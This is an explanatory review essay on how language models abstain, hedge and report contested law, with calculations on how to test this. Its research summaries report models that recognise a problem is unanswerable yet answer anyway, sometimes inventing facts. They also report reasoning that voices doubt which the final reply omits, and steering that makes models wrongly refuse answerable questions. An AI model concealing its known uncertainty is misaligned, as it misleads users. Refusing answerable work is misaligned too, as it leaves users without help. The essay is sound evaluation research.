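A model can turn down every option because it has ruled them all out or because it can't decide. For example, "None of these exemptions covers dry cleaners" is a claim about the law, while "I don't know which exemption applies" expresses the model's own uncertainty. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on both kinds of reply, using three sets of medical questions. They replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

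On the hardest set, real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" just over half the time. It chose "I don't know" in about 25% of the same cases and "I need assistance" in about 20%. Each question had four options, so random guessing would select any given option 25% of the time. The averages across all 17 models followed the same order.

Guo and colleagues treat the three options as equivalent because each avoids a wrong diagnosis, although "I don't know" would inaccurately describe a model that is confident the listed diagnoses are wrong. Still, the alternative was to choose a diagnosis that the model could otherwise reject. Rewording the safe option moved GPT-5.2 from a safe reply to a wrong one in roughly a quarter of the cases. The wording mattered far less in the logic problems that Ling and colleagues used.

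The team also offered both options at once, telling models to choose "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out everything listed and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to make a diagnosis. On average, models admitted uncertainty in 5% to 9% of cases and chose a wrong answer in 52% to 71%, depending on the set. GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty in fewer than 1% of cases. A legal test that offers both options should report them separately, because a combined abstention rate could consist almost entirely of "None of the Above" answers.

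The team's most striking claim is that merely offering "I don't know" as an option makes models choose more wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the option raised its wrong answers by 3% on the journal cases and lowered them by 2% on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the option lowered them by 6% on the journal cases and raised them by 7% on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, so the smaller changes amount to about a dozen questions.

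### Uncertainty that the reader never sees

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues reported that reasoning models often detect that a problem is unsolvable and then answer it anyway. They gave five open models maths problems made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key quantity, and told them to reply "I don't know" in such cases. On the main set of problems, the models gave that reply between 17% and 54% of the time. In some failures, the model invented a fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, it repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit.

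The team interrupted the models' reasoning, for example at the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. The models could then abstain correctly in more than half of the circular cases. The team also asked why the problem was unanswerable and often got a correct explanation, but this was a leading question because it revealed that the problem had a flaw.

Other evidence came from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity, in this case whether the problem had a solution. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. This shows that the activity contains information about the gap, but not that the model uses it, so "err knowingly" in the title is a little strong. Liu and colleagues also found that the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in the failed cases than in the successful ones, which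 suggests that the models had a weak signal more than a firm conclusion they ignored.

A probe can also pick up the style of a question. In one common test set, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that a program that only counted the words in each question could predict whether it was answerable, with an AUROC of 0.87. Testing on pairs of questions that differ only in the missing detail prevents this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the earlier probe result and found that word counts failed on such pairs, while probes still worked. Probes trained on one set of questions with an incomplete passage also worked on another, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.90. An incomplete passage is the type of gap closest to a missing section 9.

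Using this information to improve replies has been harder. Liu and colleagues inserted a prompt encouraging abstention whenever a probe's prediction passed a threshold. One model's correct abstentions rose from 17% to 61%, and its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only a point. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the same method on another model, that model wrongly abstained on a third of the answerable problems, compared with 18% for a model they had trained to stop reasoning sooner. Kamiński and colleagues made models abstain whenever a probe detected a gap, but this did worse than adding one line to the prompt.

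Altering a model's internal activity directly carries a similar risk. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), a gentle push towards refusal raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate by 26 percentage points on unanswerable maths problems and lowered it slightly on answerable ones. A push four times as strong raised the rate by 86 points on unanswerable problems and 81 points on answerable ones.

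Larger models show a comparable gap between what they can report and what they do report. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of videos. In one pair, for example, a wall hides the end of a collision in one version. GPT-5 Pro abstained on 18% of the videos whose outcome nobody could determine. When prompted to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 64%, while false abstentions rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%. In 24% of a sample of unfounded answers from a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the written reasoning expressed doubt that the reply left out.

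A legal tester can make the same comparison without access to a model's internals, using pairs of broken and sound questions. Subtracting any extra abstentions on the sound questions from the extra abstentions on the broken ones gives a rough estimate of how much doubt the model could have reported without being told to.

### How readers act on hedges

*U-Lens* (2026) reviews studies that found hedges can change readers' trust in an answer, their reliance on it and their decisions. Whether those decisions improve depends on which answers are hedged. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 participants, who read recorded exchanges in which a model had placed a puzzle piece. Most participants couldn't see which piece the model had placed. With the model's original message, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling wrong placements from right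 ones.

In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge whenever the placement was wrong. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones. Some of this improvement came from the description, and the researchers knew which placements were wrong, whereas a model in use does not. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of about 0.55, to decide where to put the same hedges, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions.

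A small calculation shows why the placement matters so much. Suppose a model gives 100 legal answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| Answers that carry a hedge | Wrong among the hedged | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 of 100 (20%) | no answers left |
| 30 at random | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| 16 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones | 16 of 24 (67%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |

A caveat on every answer carries no information about any particular answer. The reader knew before reading it that one answer in five was wrong, and the chance is still one in five afterwards. In general, a hedge changes the odds that an answer is wrong by this factor:

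share of wrong answers hedged / share of right answers hedged

If the model hedges everything, the factor is 1/1 and the odds stay the same. In the last row it is 0.8/0.1, so a hedge multiplies the odds by eight. The same two shares give an AUROC for hedges, because a reply either has one or doesn't:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

This score is 0.5 when a model adds a caveat to every answer and 0.85 for the last row. A tester can therefore score "probably" and "I think" without deciding what percentage each phrase stands for.

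A standard caveat may still help if it persuades people who don't check answers to start checking some of them. But it doesn't help them choose what to check, and people easily miss warnings. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, notes that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error.

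Even a well-placed uncertainty flag helps only a reader who can act on it. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied more on a system's recommendations when it showed high confidence, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the system. The dry cleaner has the same problem if the model's answer gives 60% confidence that she must register but doesn't mention that the uncertainty is about section 9.

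## Testing whether models report disagreement

Testing whether a model reports disagreement requires questions on which legal authorities disagree. Testers can't create such questions by deleting a section or an answer option. The most convenient source is appeals that divided the judges, because a dissent shows that at least one judge who heard the whole case thought the other side should win. The majority and dissenting opinions also set out the arguments for each side.

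### Appeals that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from US federal courts of appeals cases in which a three-judge panel split two to one. They left out very short decisions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They then had OpenAI's o1 condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and instructed it to make both sides equally strong, change the names and give no hint of who had won.

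Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models which party should prevail, putting each question to them 20 times in identical words, with settings that minimize variation. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

A legal expert compared pairs of replies in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The replies differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In a case about commercial speech, for example, they disagreed on whether a restriction went further than necessary. Someone who asked once would get a competent argument for one party and no sign that a second attempt might favour the other.

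Such wavering would be a poor way to detect contested law. Claude 3.5 named the same winner all 20 times on 89.4% of the questions, although every question had divided a panel of judges. The study also has no unanimous appeals for comparison, so it can't show whether models waver more when the law is contested.

A dissent is an imperfect label too. Judges may agree on the law and split over the facts or a point of procedure. Once the court has ruled, the majority's view binds the lower courts in the court's region even if the vote was close, so a model asked about the point today should state the rule and perhaps mention the dissent. Two appeal courts can also each be unanimous and still contradict each other, as in the dry cleaner's case. Conflicts between courts probably make better test questions, because no binding ruling has settled them.

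### How far an argument can sway a model

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used split decisions to test whether a model's verdict depends on which model argues the case. The test used five of the 500 American questions and five recent split decisions from each of two other courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty judges, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, then read the facts with one argument for each side.

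The advocates appeared on either side at random. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half of its cases, so Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from half:

persuadability = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 out of 100 cases, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Across all pairs of advocates, the judges' average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

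Some of this is welcome, because a judge should respond to good arguments. But the order of the arguments shouldn't matter. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order, the share of results that changed ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for GPT-5 nano at its minimal reasoning setting. Choosing by coin toss would have changed 50%. GPT-5 nano at that setting also had the lowest persuadability of all 20 judges, but the order test suggests that this was mostly because it failed to tell the arguments apart, not because it was firm.

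Neither experiment tests whether a model would tell a user that the law is contested, because both required the model to name a winner. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme followed each reply with a request to sum up which party should prevail, and counted only the name. The first reply may well have described the case as close. Suttle and Lillis told the models to decide as a court would and to put only the winner's name on the last line. The models nearly always did so, and only 35 of about 24,000 trials were excluded for lack of a clear name.

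This is a sensible way to study an artificial judge, since a court has to pick a winner, but the dry cleaner isn't asking for a ruling. It would help her far more to hear "You probably have to register, but two appeal courts disagree about it" than "You have to register". Both experiments would record these replies as the same answer.

### When models disagree with each other

Different models sometimes give different answers to the same legal question, which might seem to show that the question is open. In October, Rhodes (2026) reported in *Not Self-Decidable* that four models failed to agree on 65% of the conditions taken from the EU AI Act.

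But Rhodes had asked them whether a fixed procedure could check each condition in a legal rule or whether it called for judgment, not what the Act requires. The study called these single conditions predicates. For example, a rule might require someone to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. Two lawyers could agree about what the duty means and still disagree about whether a program could check it.

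The 65% also depends heavily on the set-up. Rhodes counted a condition as contested unless all the models gave it the same label, so adding a model can raise the rate but can't lower it. With three models, the rate was 54%. Longer instructions with worked examples cut the four-model rate to 34%, although the Act was the same. The models had to choose one label and weren't allowed to hedge.

Some of the disagreement between models is only a difference in strictness. Out of 231 conditions from the AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145 as checkable. Llama's 145 included 39 of the 41 that GPT-4o chose.

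Rhodes concludes that models can't reliably tell which rules need judgment, but doesn't claim that the Act is contested. Agreement among models isn't a more reliable guide. On a separate set of rules for software that handles credit, all four models agreed that 41 rules were checkable, but seven of those weren't, according to the reference labels. In the appeals that had divided the judges, any two of the three main models named the same winner 70% to 79% of the time.

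Legal disagreement consists of conflicting rulings, statutes and official positions, which a lawyer can look up. If three models answer "yes" and a fourth answers "no", it may be worth checking for such a conflict, but the person asking would still need to know how each court had ruled.

### Three outputs for a treaty question

In July 2026, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, proposed that legal systems built on language models should have three kinds of output:

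- a settled answer, when the provisions clearly support one conclusion
- a structured account of competing obligations, marked as contested, when different treaties require different things of the same party for the same activity
- a notice of incompleteness, when the system may have missed relevant provisions

The example comes from marine biodiversity law. A research group collects genetic material from sea creatures, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly on the high seas next to them. The group relies on traditional knowledge from an Indigenous community. It puts the genetic sequences in an open database, and a company later uses them to develop a product. The question is who must share the benefits with whom.

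Part of the answer is settled. The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement) requires its parties to notify a central clearing house before collection and to ensure that the material and sequences go into publicly accessible repositories. No other treaty contradicts these requirements.

It is harder to determine the share of benefits owed to a community whose traditional knowledge was used. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on access to genetic resources, requires users of traditional knowledge to share the benefits with the community that holds it, but it doesn't extend to traditional knowledge about genetic resources from the high seas. The BBNJ Agreement covers the high seas but leaves open how its own rules on benefits fit with the Protocol's. Nanda and colleagues want the system to describe both sets of obligations and say that the relationship between them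 is contested. They treat the law itself as unsettled, so more training data couldn't resolve the question.

The notice of incompleteness matters because the search behind such an answer is unreliable. Experts had sorted 377 provisions from three treaties by who owes what to whom, and four models had to find the provisions relevant to 15 questions. The best model found only 53% of them. Most of the missed provisions were duties to share benefits that depend on several conditions at once. If a system has a 53% chance of finding each provision, independently of the others, it will find both sides of a two-provision conflict only about 28% of the time. Otherwise it can't report the conflict, and if it finds only one of the provisions, it may treat that one as a settled answer.

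Without an expert's list, a system can't measure what it has missed. Nanda and colleagues suggest checking whether each retrieved provision refers to another that the search didn't find, and otherwise presenting the results as a list of provisions found, not a full account of the law. The dry cleaner's section 4 would trigger this check because it refers to section 9.

The proposal is motivated by fairness. Small island states and Indigenous communities often have no specialist lawyers to notice when a confident answer relies on one of several possible readings, and the answer may leave out the reading that favours them.

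Nobody has yet tested whether models choose the right output under this design. The hardest part may be telling a conflict from an overlap, where two treaties put different duties on the same state but the state can perform both. A system that marks every overlap as contested would alarm people needlessly. The marine example is closer to an unanswered question than to a conflict. A full disagreement report would also have to name the states or tribunals that have taken a side, and this example names none.

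### The case for a single answer

Some lawyers would deny that a model should leave hard questions open. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. On this view, when two judges disagree, at least one is mistaken, and a model that reports only that the courts disagree has not fully answered the question.

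Dworkin's view is compatible with reporting disagreement, because a report of what each court has held remains true even if one of the courts is wrong. A right answer that courts have yet to accept won't protect the dry cleaner from a fine. Dworkin's view also gives the model a reason to say which side it finds stronger, provided that it presents this as its own assessment. It is unclear how much weight that assessment deserves, since swapping two arguments could reverse the verdict in at least a tenth of the trials by Suttle and Lillis.

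A more practical case for single answers comes from American judges who interpret legal texts by their ordinary meaning, the way an ordinary speaker of English would understand them. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the debate. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers would be the most useful way to settle such questions. Judges can't run a poll for every case, and their own intuitions or a favourite dictionary may mislead them. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeal court, has argued that language models could help because they learn from a very wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel have argued similarly.

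Newsom's first example was an insurance dispute, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which depended on whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping". He asked a model that question. In a later case, he described models more cautiously, as one aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses *Snell* to illustrate what it calls ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings and the usual human process of arguing over the meaning never takes place. "Landscaping" could mean making a garden look better, maintaining its plants or reshaping the ground. A judge would compare these readings and give public reasons for choosing one, which the losing side could challenge on appeal. The model answered that installing a trampoline can or can't be landscaping,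 depending on the prompt, as though this were a fact.

Most critics of Newsom's method doubt that models are reliable enough, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there is one correct answer for a reliable model to find. They set aside the philosophical debate about whether the law is ever fully determinate, and point out that even judges who stick closely to the text mostly accept that some hard cases require their own judgment. They would worry more if every model gave the same answer, because the agreement would make a choice look like a fact. They accept some simplification, since a model often has to pick one reading to be useful.

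A poll illustrates why models should be tested on whether they report disagreement. If 55 of 100 people thought that a trampoline was landscaping and 45 didn't, the useful finding would be that people are divided, which a model leaves out if it just answers "yes".

Purushothama and colleagues tested 14 open models and GPT-4 on 138 items from an earlier study that was close to a poll. In that study, 1,338 people judged whether various insurance policies covered a loss, for example whether a satnav in a car is a car "accessory". They could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". The models were given each item in nine versions. Small changes, such as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", could produce very different conclusions, and the models' judgments matched people's moderately at best. These results count against using these models as a substitute for a poll. But the models had to answer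 yes or no, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised the items that divided people.

Official guidance can also present ambiguous questions as settled. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research on the American tax authority's automated assistant, which leads people through yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and learn only later that courts disagree on the point.

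### What a good report has to contain

Grading a disagreement report takes at least four checks: whether the model identifies the conflict, states each position, attributes each one to its source, and concludes no more than the sources allow. The table applies these checks to replies about the two appeal courts in the dry cleaner example, here called the Northern and the Southern.

| Reply | Notices | States both sides | Attributes them | Conclusion fits |
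|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solvent in the machine is stored, so you must register." | No | No | No | No |
| "The law on this is unclear." | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| "Some courts say that it is stored, others that it is in use." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The Northern court says stored and the Southern says in use, so you must register." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The Northern court says stored and the Southern says in use. Neither binds your local court, so registering is the cautious course." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

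Grading replies only on whether they mention the conflict would give the last four similar scores, although only the last one contains everything she needs.

Many models fail even the first check. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on business questions from six fields, including law. In 309 cases, the documents supplied to the model contradicted each other. GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5% of these conflicts, and DeepSeek R1, the best of the group, recognised 44.3%. All 13 did better on questions whose instructions explicitly told them how to handle gaps and conflicts. Those questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the earlier finding that models often notice a problem without mentioning it until someone asks. The conflicts were factual contradictions between passages, so the test doesn't cover rival rulings on a point of law.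 Most of the models date from 2025.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, automate part of the grading. A language model splits a reply into separate claims and compares each claim with every source document. It labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of the reply's claims that are in conflict:

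conflict count = claims in conflict / all claims

A second score measures how lopsided the evidence is. It is the share of contradicting documents among those that either support or contradict a claim, averaged over all claims. An even split gives 0.5, and nine supporting documents to one contradicting document gives 0.1. Lower is better on both scores.

Older measures of factual accuracy often pass a claim if any document supports it. Under such a measure, "solvent in the machine is stored" would get full marks because the Northern court ruled that way. ConflictScore also detects the Southern court's contrary ruling. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even when it supports only part of the claim, to encourage replies that mention both sides.

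To test the labels, the team collected 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets, none of them about law. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether the documents conflicted in 93.5% of cases. Of the 50 errors the team examined, 28 were due to faults in the reference labels.

The score is less convincing when applied to whole replies. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote 100 short reports from conflicting web pages. About half of their claims were in conflict, and telling the models to be balanced hardly helped. Adding detailed rules on hedging and attribution changed the share of claims in conflict from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B.

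The models may have ignored the rules, but the team suggests that the scoring method may partly explain the result. A model that follows instructions to attribute its statements will write "A says this" and "B says that". When the answer is split into separate claims, each one seems to take a side, as the dry cleaner's case illustrates.

| Claims in the reply | Northern ruling | Southern ruling | Conflict count |
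|---|---|---|---|
| "It is stored." | Supports | Contradicts | 1 of 1 |
| "Courts differ on whether it is stored or in use." | Supports in part | Supports in part | 0 of 1 |
| "The Northern court says that it is stored." | Supports | Contradicts | 1 of 2 so far |
| "The Southern court says that it is in use." | Contradicts | Supports | 2 of 2 |

The last two rows form one reply, which is the most useful of the three but scores as badly as the flat statement that the solvent is stored. Strictly, the Southern ruling doesn't contradict a claim about what the Northern court said, but a labeller that looks only at the subject could easily mark the two as contradictory. A reply of "I can't say" makes no claim about the law, so there is nothing for a ruling to contradict. For legal use, a tester would have to keep attributed statements together and check separately that both positions appear.

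ConflictScore also gives all documents equal weight. Liu and colleagues fed the detected conflicts back to models so that they could revise their answers to a set of tricky factual questions. Accuracy rose for all four models tested, in the best case from 84.9% to 89.0%. But one model's answer about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore got worse. The model first gave the reference answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It then counted several official-looking pages that said otherwise and switched to "yes", whereas a lawyer would have checked the statute.

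### Weighing conflicting studies

Medical researchers face a similar problem when studies disagree. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, published a benchmark in November with 3,602 questions, each accompanied by two to four abstracts of research papers. An AI agent sorted the questions into four groups, and the team kept only those for which two reviewers had confirmed the group:

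- 1,440 with compatible findings, which the model should combine
- 901 with an apparent conflict, which a difference between the studies explains, such as the type of cell they used
- 780 with a substantive conflict, which nothing in the abstracts explains
- 481 with insufficient evidence, where the abstracts don't address the question

The second group contains sources that only appear to disagree. For example, two court rulings can seem to conflict when one concerned solvent in a running machine and the other concerned solvent in a sealed drum. A model that reports a split between courts is wrong, because the rulings address different facts.

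The eight models tested often misjudged the type of conflict, mostly by understating the disagreement. On average, they recognised 50.6% of the substantive conflicts and classified another 34.9% as apparent ones. They also classified 29.7% of the apparent conflicts as compatible findings.

When answering, six of the eight models did well on everything except substantive conflicts. The other two, Gemma 3 and a medical model built from it, also passed only slightly more than half of the questions with insufficient evidence. On the substantive conflicts, all eight matched the right substances and outcomes more than 95% of the time, so they had read the abstracts correctly. But they took the benchmark's "required action" in only 17.1% of cases on average, even when told that the conflict was substantive and how to handle it. Without that help, the average was 6.3%.

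The required action is to commit to the better-supported conclusion and mention the contrary findings as limitations. A reply that only laid out both sides would fail, so the 17.1% measures nearly the opposite of how often models report disagreement properly. In 69% of the answers that didn't match the reference conclusion, the model named no preferred conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, keeping only conflicts in which the reviewers thought one conclusion was clearly better supported, for instance because a randomised trial outweighs a preliminary experiment. A doctor is worse off reading "studies disagree" when a good trial has answered the question. But some of their examples look debatable. In one, two of the supplied abstracts report that a heart hormone called ANP stimulates the enzyme renin, while another reports that ANP inhibits it. The reference answer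 is inhibition. The team concedes that other interpretations may have some support in highly contentious cases.

Stronger models also failed differently. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the reference most often, in 33.9% of the substantive conflicts, and in 42% of its failures it chose another conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. Some of those choices may be reasonable differences of opinion. The grading is also uncertain, since the share of answers that matched the reference rose from 14.6% to 23.6% when a second model judge regraded 144 answers about substantive conflicts.

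Telling models the type of conflict and the rule for handling it made them commit to an answer more often, but the abstracts supported their reasons less, and the models contradicted themselves more often.

A good abstention score is weak evidence that a model will report disagreement. With the same help, Gemini passed every question where the evidence was insufficient but only 45% of those where there was a substantive conflict.

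### False balance on settled questions

Whether a model should commit to one answer depends on the authority of the sources. If two appeal courts of equal rank disagree, it is accurate to report both positions without choosing between them. If the supreme court has since ruled that solvent in a machine counts as stored, the same reply is false balance, because it presents a settled question as open. The dry cleaner might then decide not to register, wrongly thinking she has a legal argument.

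In legal questions, a model trained to credit both sides may treat an overruled decision as still good law, because a search can return the decision and its reasoning still reads well. The model may make the same mistake with a dissent, which reads like a judgment but isn't binding.

Tests with only contested questions can't detect false balance, just as tests with only unanswerable questions can't detect needless refusals. A model that added "but courts disagree" to every answer would do very well on the 500 split appeals. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions a lawyer asks are contested, and a model reports a dispute on 90% of contested questions and 30% of settled ones. For every 100 questions, it would report 9 real disputes and 27 that don't exist.

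| Per 100 questions | Contested | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 10 | 90 |
| Model reports a dispute | 9 | 27 |

Only 9 of the model's 36 reports of a dispute would be right, so a lawyer would soon learn to ignore them. Because most everyday legal questions are probably settled, the rate of false reports on settled questions matters more than the 90%.

### A legal test

Together these methods would allow a proper legal test. The tester would start with a real conflict between two appeal courts over the same words and prepare several versions of it, changing the names so that models can't rely on memory. For the dry cleaner, the versions might look like this.

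| What the model receives | Reply that fits |
|---|---|
| Two rulings of equal rank that read "storing" differently | Both positions, the court behind each, and the fact that neither binds the local court |
| The same two rulings and a later supreme court decision that agrees with one | The supreme court's rule, with no suggestion that the point is still open |
| Two rulings that reach different results because one concerned a sealed drum | The ruling that fits her machine, and why the other doesn't apply |
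| One ruling, which mentions that another court disagrees | That ruling, and a request for the missing one |

Graders would apply the four checks to each reply and separately report how often the model gives a full report when the courts are divided and how often it invents or revives a dispute when they aren't. They should also present the rulings in both orders, given how often order alone changed a verdict in the persuasion study.

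None of the studies described here tests whether models report disagreement about the law, although together they provide most of what such a test would need. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use real contested legal questions and estimate that about 13,000 more federal appeals would meet their criteria, but they ask the model to pick a winner. *EnterpriseRAG* includes law but tests factual contradictions. The medical benchmark has the most careful grading but doesn't cover law. Taranukhin and Shwartz have a label for "unsettled" law but have tried it on only a handful of hand-written replies.

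Changing the last line of each of the 500 split appeals to "How settled is the law on this point?" would be easy but not enough, because each summary already presents both sides with equal strength. A model could report a dispute by repeating what it had just read, and unanimous appeals summarised in the same way would look just as contested. The model needs the rulings themselves, or at least their dates, courts and holdings, to work out which one prevails.

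The labels would also need dates, because a new supreme court ruling can turn a good disagreement report into false balance.

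## Whether accuracy and behavioural measures agree

If the most accurate model were always the best at abstaining, testers could count right answers and skip most of the work described so far. Two legal tests publish enough figures to check this, one on missing court holdings and one on missing provisions of fire-safety law. A suitable measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, the formula is

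rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Neither study reports such a correlation, so the ones below are new calculations from the published tables.

### Ranking the models twice

The first table ranks the ten models that Demir tested on court holdings. The accuracy ranking uses the original questions, which always list the right holding. The other two rankings use the version that sometimes omits it.

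| Model | Accuracy | Fewest wrong picks | Fewest false abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| pplx-decider | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| d1-ultra | 3 | 3 | 8= |
| Jev | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 8 | 5 | 8= |
| Mistral Small | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The squared differences between the first two columns add up to 46, which gives a correlation of 1 − 276/990, or about 0.72. More accurate models therefore tended to make fewer wrong picks, but in 11 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, the more accurate model made more. A firm that chose between two of these models on accuracy alone would get the one that was worse at abstaining about a quarter of the time.

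Shuffling the ranks at random would produce a correlation this high only about once in a hundred tries, so the two measures are probably related. The strength of the relationship is much less certain. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.15, where accuracy would be almost useless for predicting the other measure, to 0.93, where it could nearly replace it. Even that interval depends on treating the models as a random sample, which they aren't, since two are versions of GPT-6 Luna.

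The result also depends on including weak models. GPT-4o-mini came last on both measures, and without it the correlation falls to 0.62. Among the four most accurate models, the correlation is −0.4. Four models are too few to support a conclusion on their own, but people usually choose between the most accurate models, where accuracy differs least and is least likely to decide the choice.

Chae and colleagues tested only five models on fire-safety law. The models' ranking by accuracy when given both provisions has a correlation of 0.6 with their ranking by how often they declined when one provision was missing. HyperClovaX-14B accounts for much of the disagreement because it ranked third on accuracy and last on declining. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.8, while leaving out GPT-4o lowers it to 0.4. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 21 would give a correlation of 0.6 or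 more by chance. The approximate confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 0.97, so the result doesn't establish whether the relationship is positive or negative.

The two measures should be somewhat related, because both tasks draw on the same skill. A model that can't tell which holding fits a passage will also struggle to see that none does. But the measures can move in opposite directions when a developer changes one model. A comparison across models can hide this, because stronger models tend to be better at most things. Further training on legal text made both Qwen3 models more accurate but less likely to decline when a provision was missing, and the reasoning training that Kirichenko and colleagues examined had a similar effect.

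### Willingness to abstain and knowing when to

A model can make few wrong picks because it is good at recognising when the answer is missing, or just because it declines a lot. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on accuracy, but Gemini's rate of wrong picks was 18.7 points lower.

Gemini also answered "none" more often, even when the right holding was present. Because pplx-decider returns a probability for "none", Demir could lower the threshold for that answer until both models had the same rate of false abstentions.

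| | False abstentions | Missing holdings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2% | 62.2% |
| pplx-decider, own answers | 1.8% | 43.5% |
| pplx-decider, lower threshold for "none" | 4.2% | 57.7% |

At equal caution, the gap shrinks from 18.7 points to 4.5. About three quarters of the original difference therefore came from how readily each model declined, and about a quarter from how well it recognised a missing holding. The other five generative models made more wrong picks than pplx-decider and d1-ultra before caution was equalised. When matched to the false-abstention rate of any of these five, both decision models still recognised more missing holdings than that model did.

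Nobody can adjust the generative models in this way, but signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers an approximate alternative. Its measure of sensitivity, d′, needs only two rates:

d′ = z(share of missing holdings recognised) − z(false-abstention rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that answers "none" equally often whether or not the holding is missing scores 0, however often that is. Gemini scores 0.31 − (−1.73), or 2.04, and pplx-decider scores 1.93. Jev made the fewest wrong picks but scores only 1.16, sixth of the ten, because much of its apparent caution was a general tendency to answer "none", whether or not the holding was missing.

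The formula assumes that a model's uncertainty follows a bell curve. This seems reasonable at least for pplx-decider, since the formula predicts that the model would recognise about 58% of missing holdings at Gemini's rate of false abstentions, and the observed figure is 57.7%.

| Accuracy on the original questions compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Avoiding wrong picks | 0.72 |
| Avoiding false abstentions | 0.01 |
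| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 |

Accuracy was therefore a strong predictor of how well these models could tell the two kinds of question apart, but it did not predict how often they would decline a question they could have answered. Part of the 0.93 correlation arises because both versions of the test use the same passages and most of the same holdings. Models that made fewer wrong picks also tended to make more false abstentions (the correlation between the two rankings, each ordered from fewest errors to most, is −0.57).

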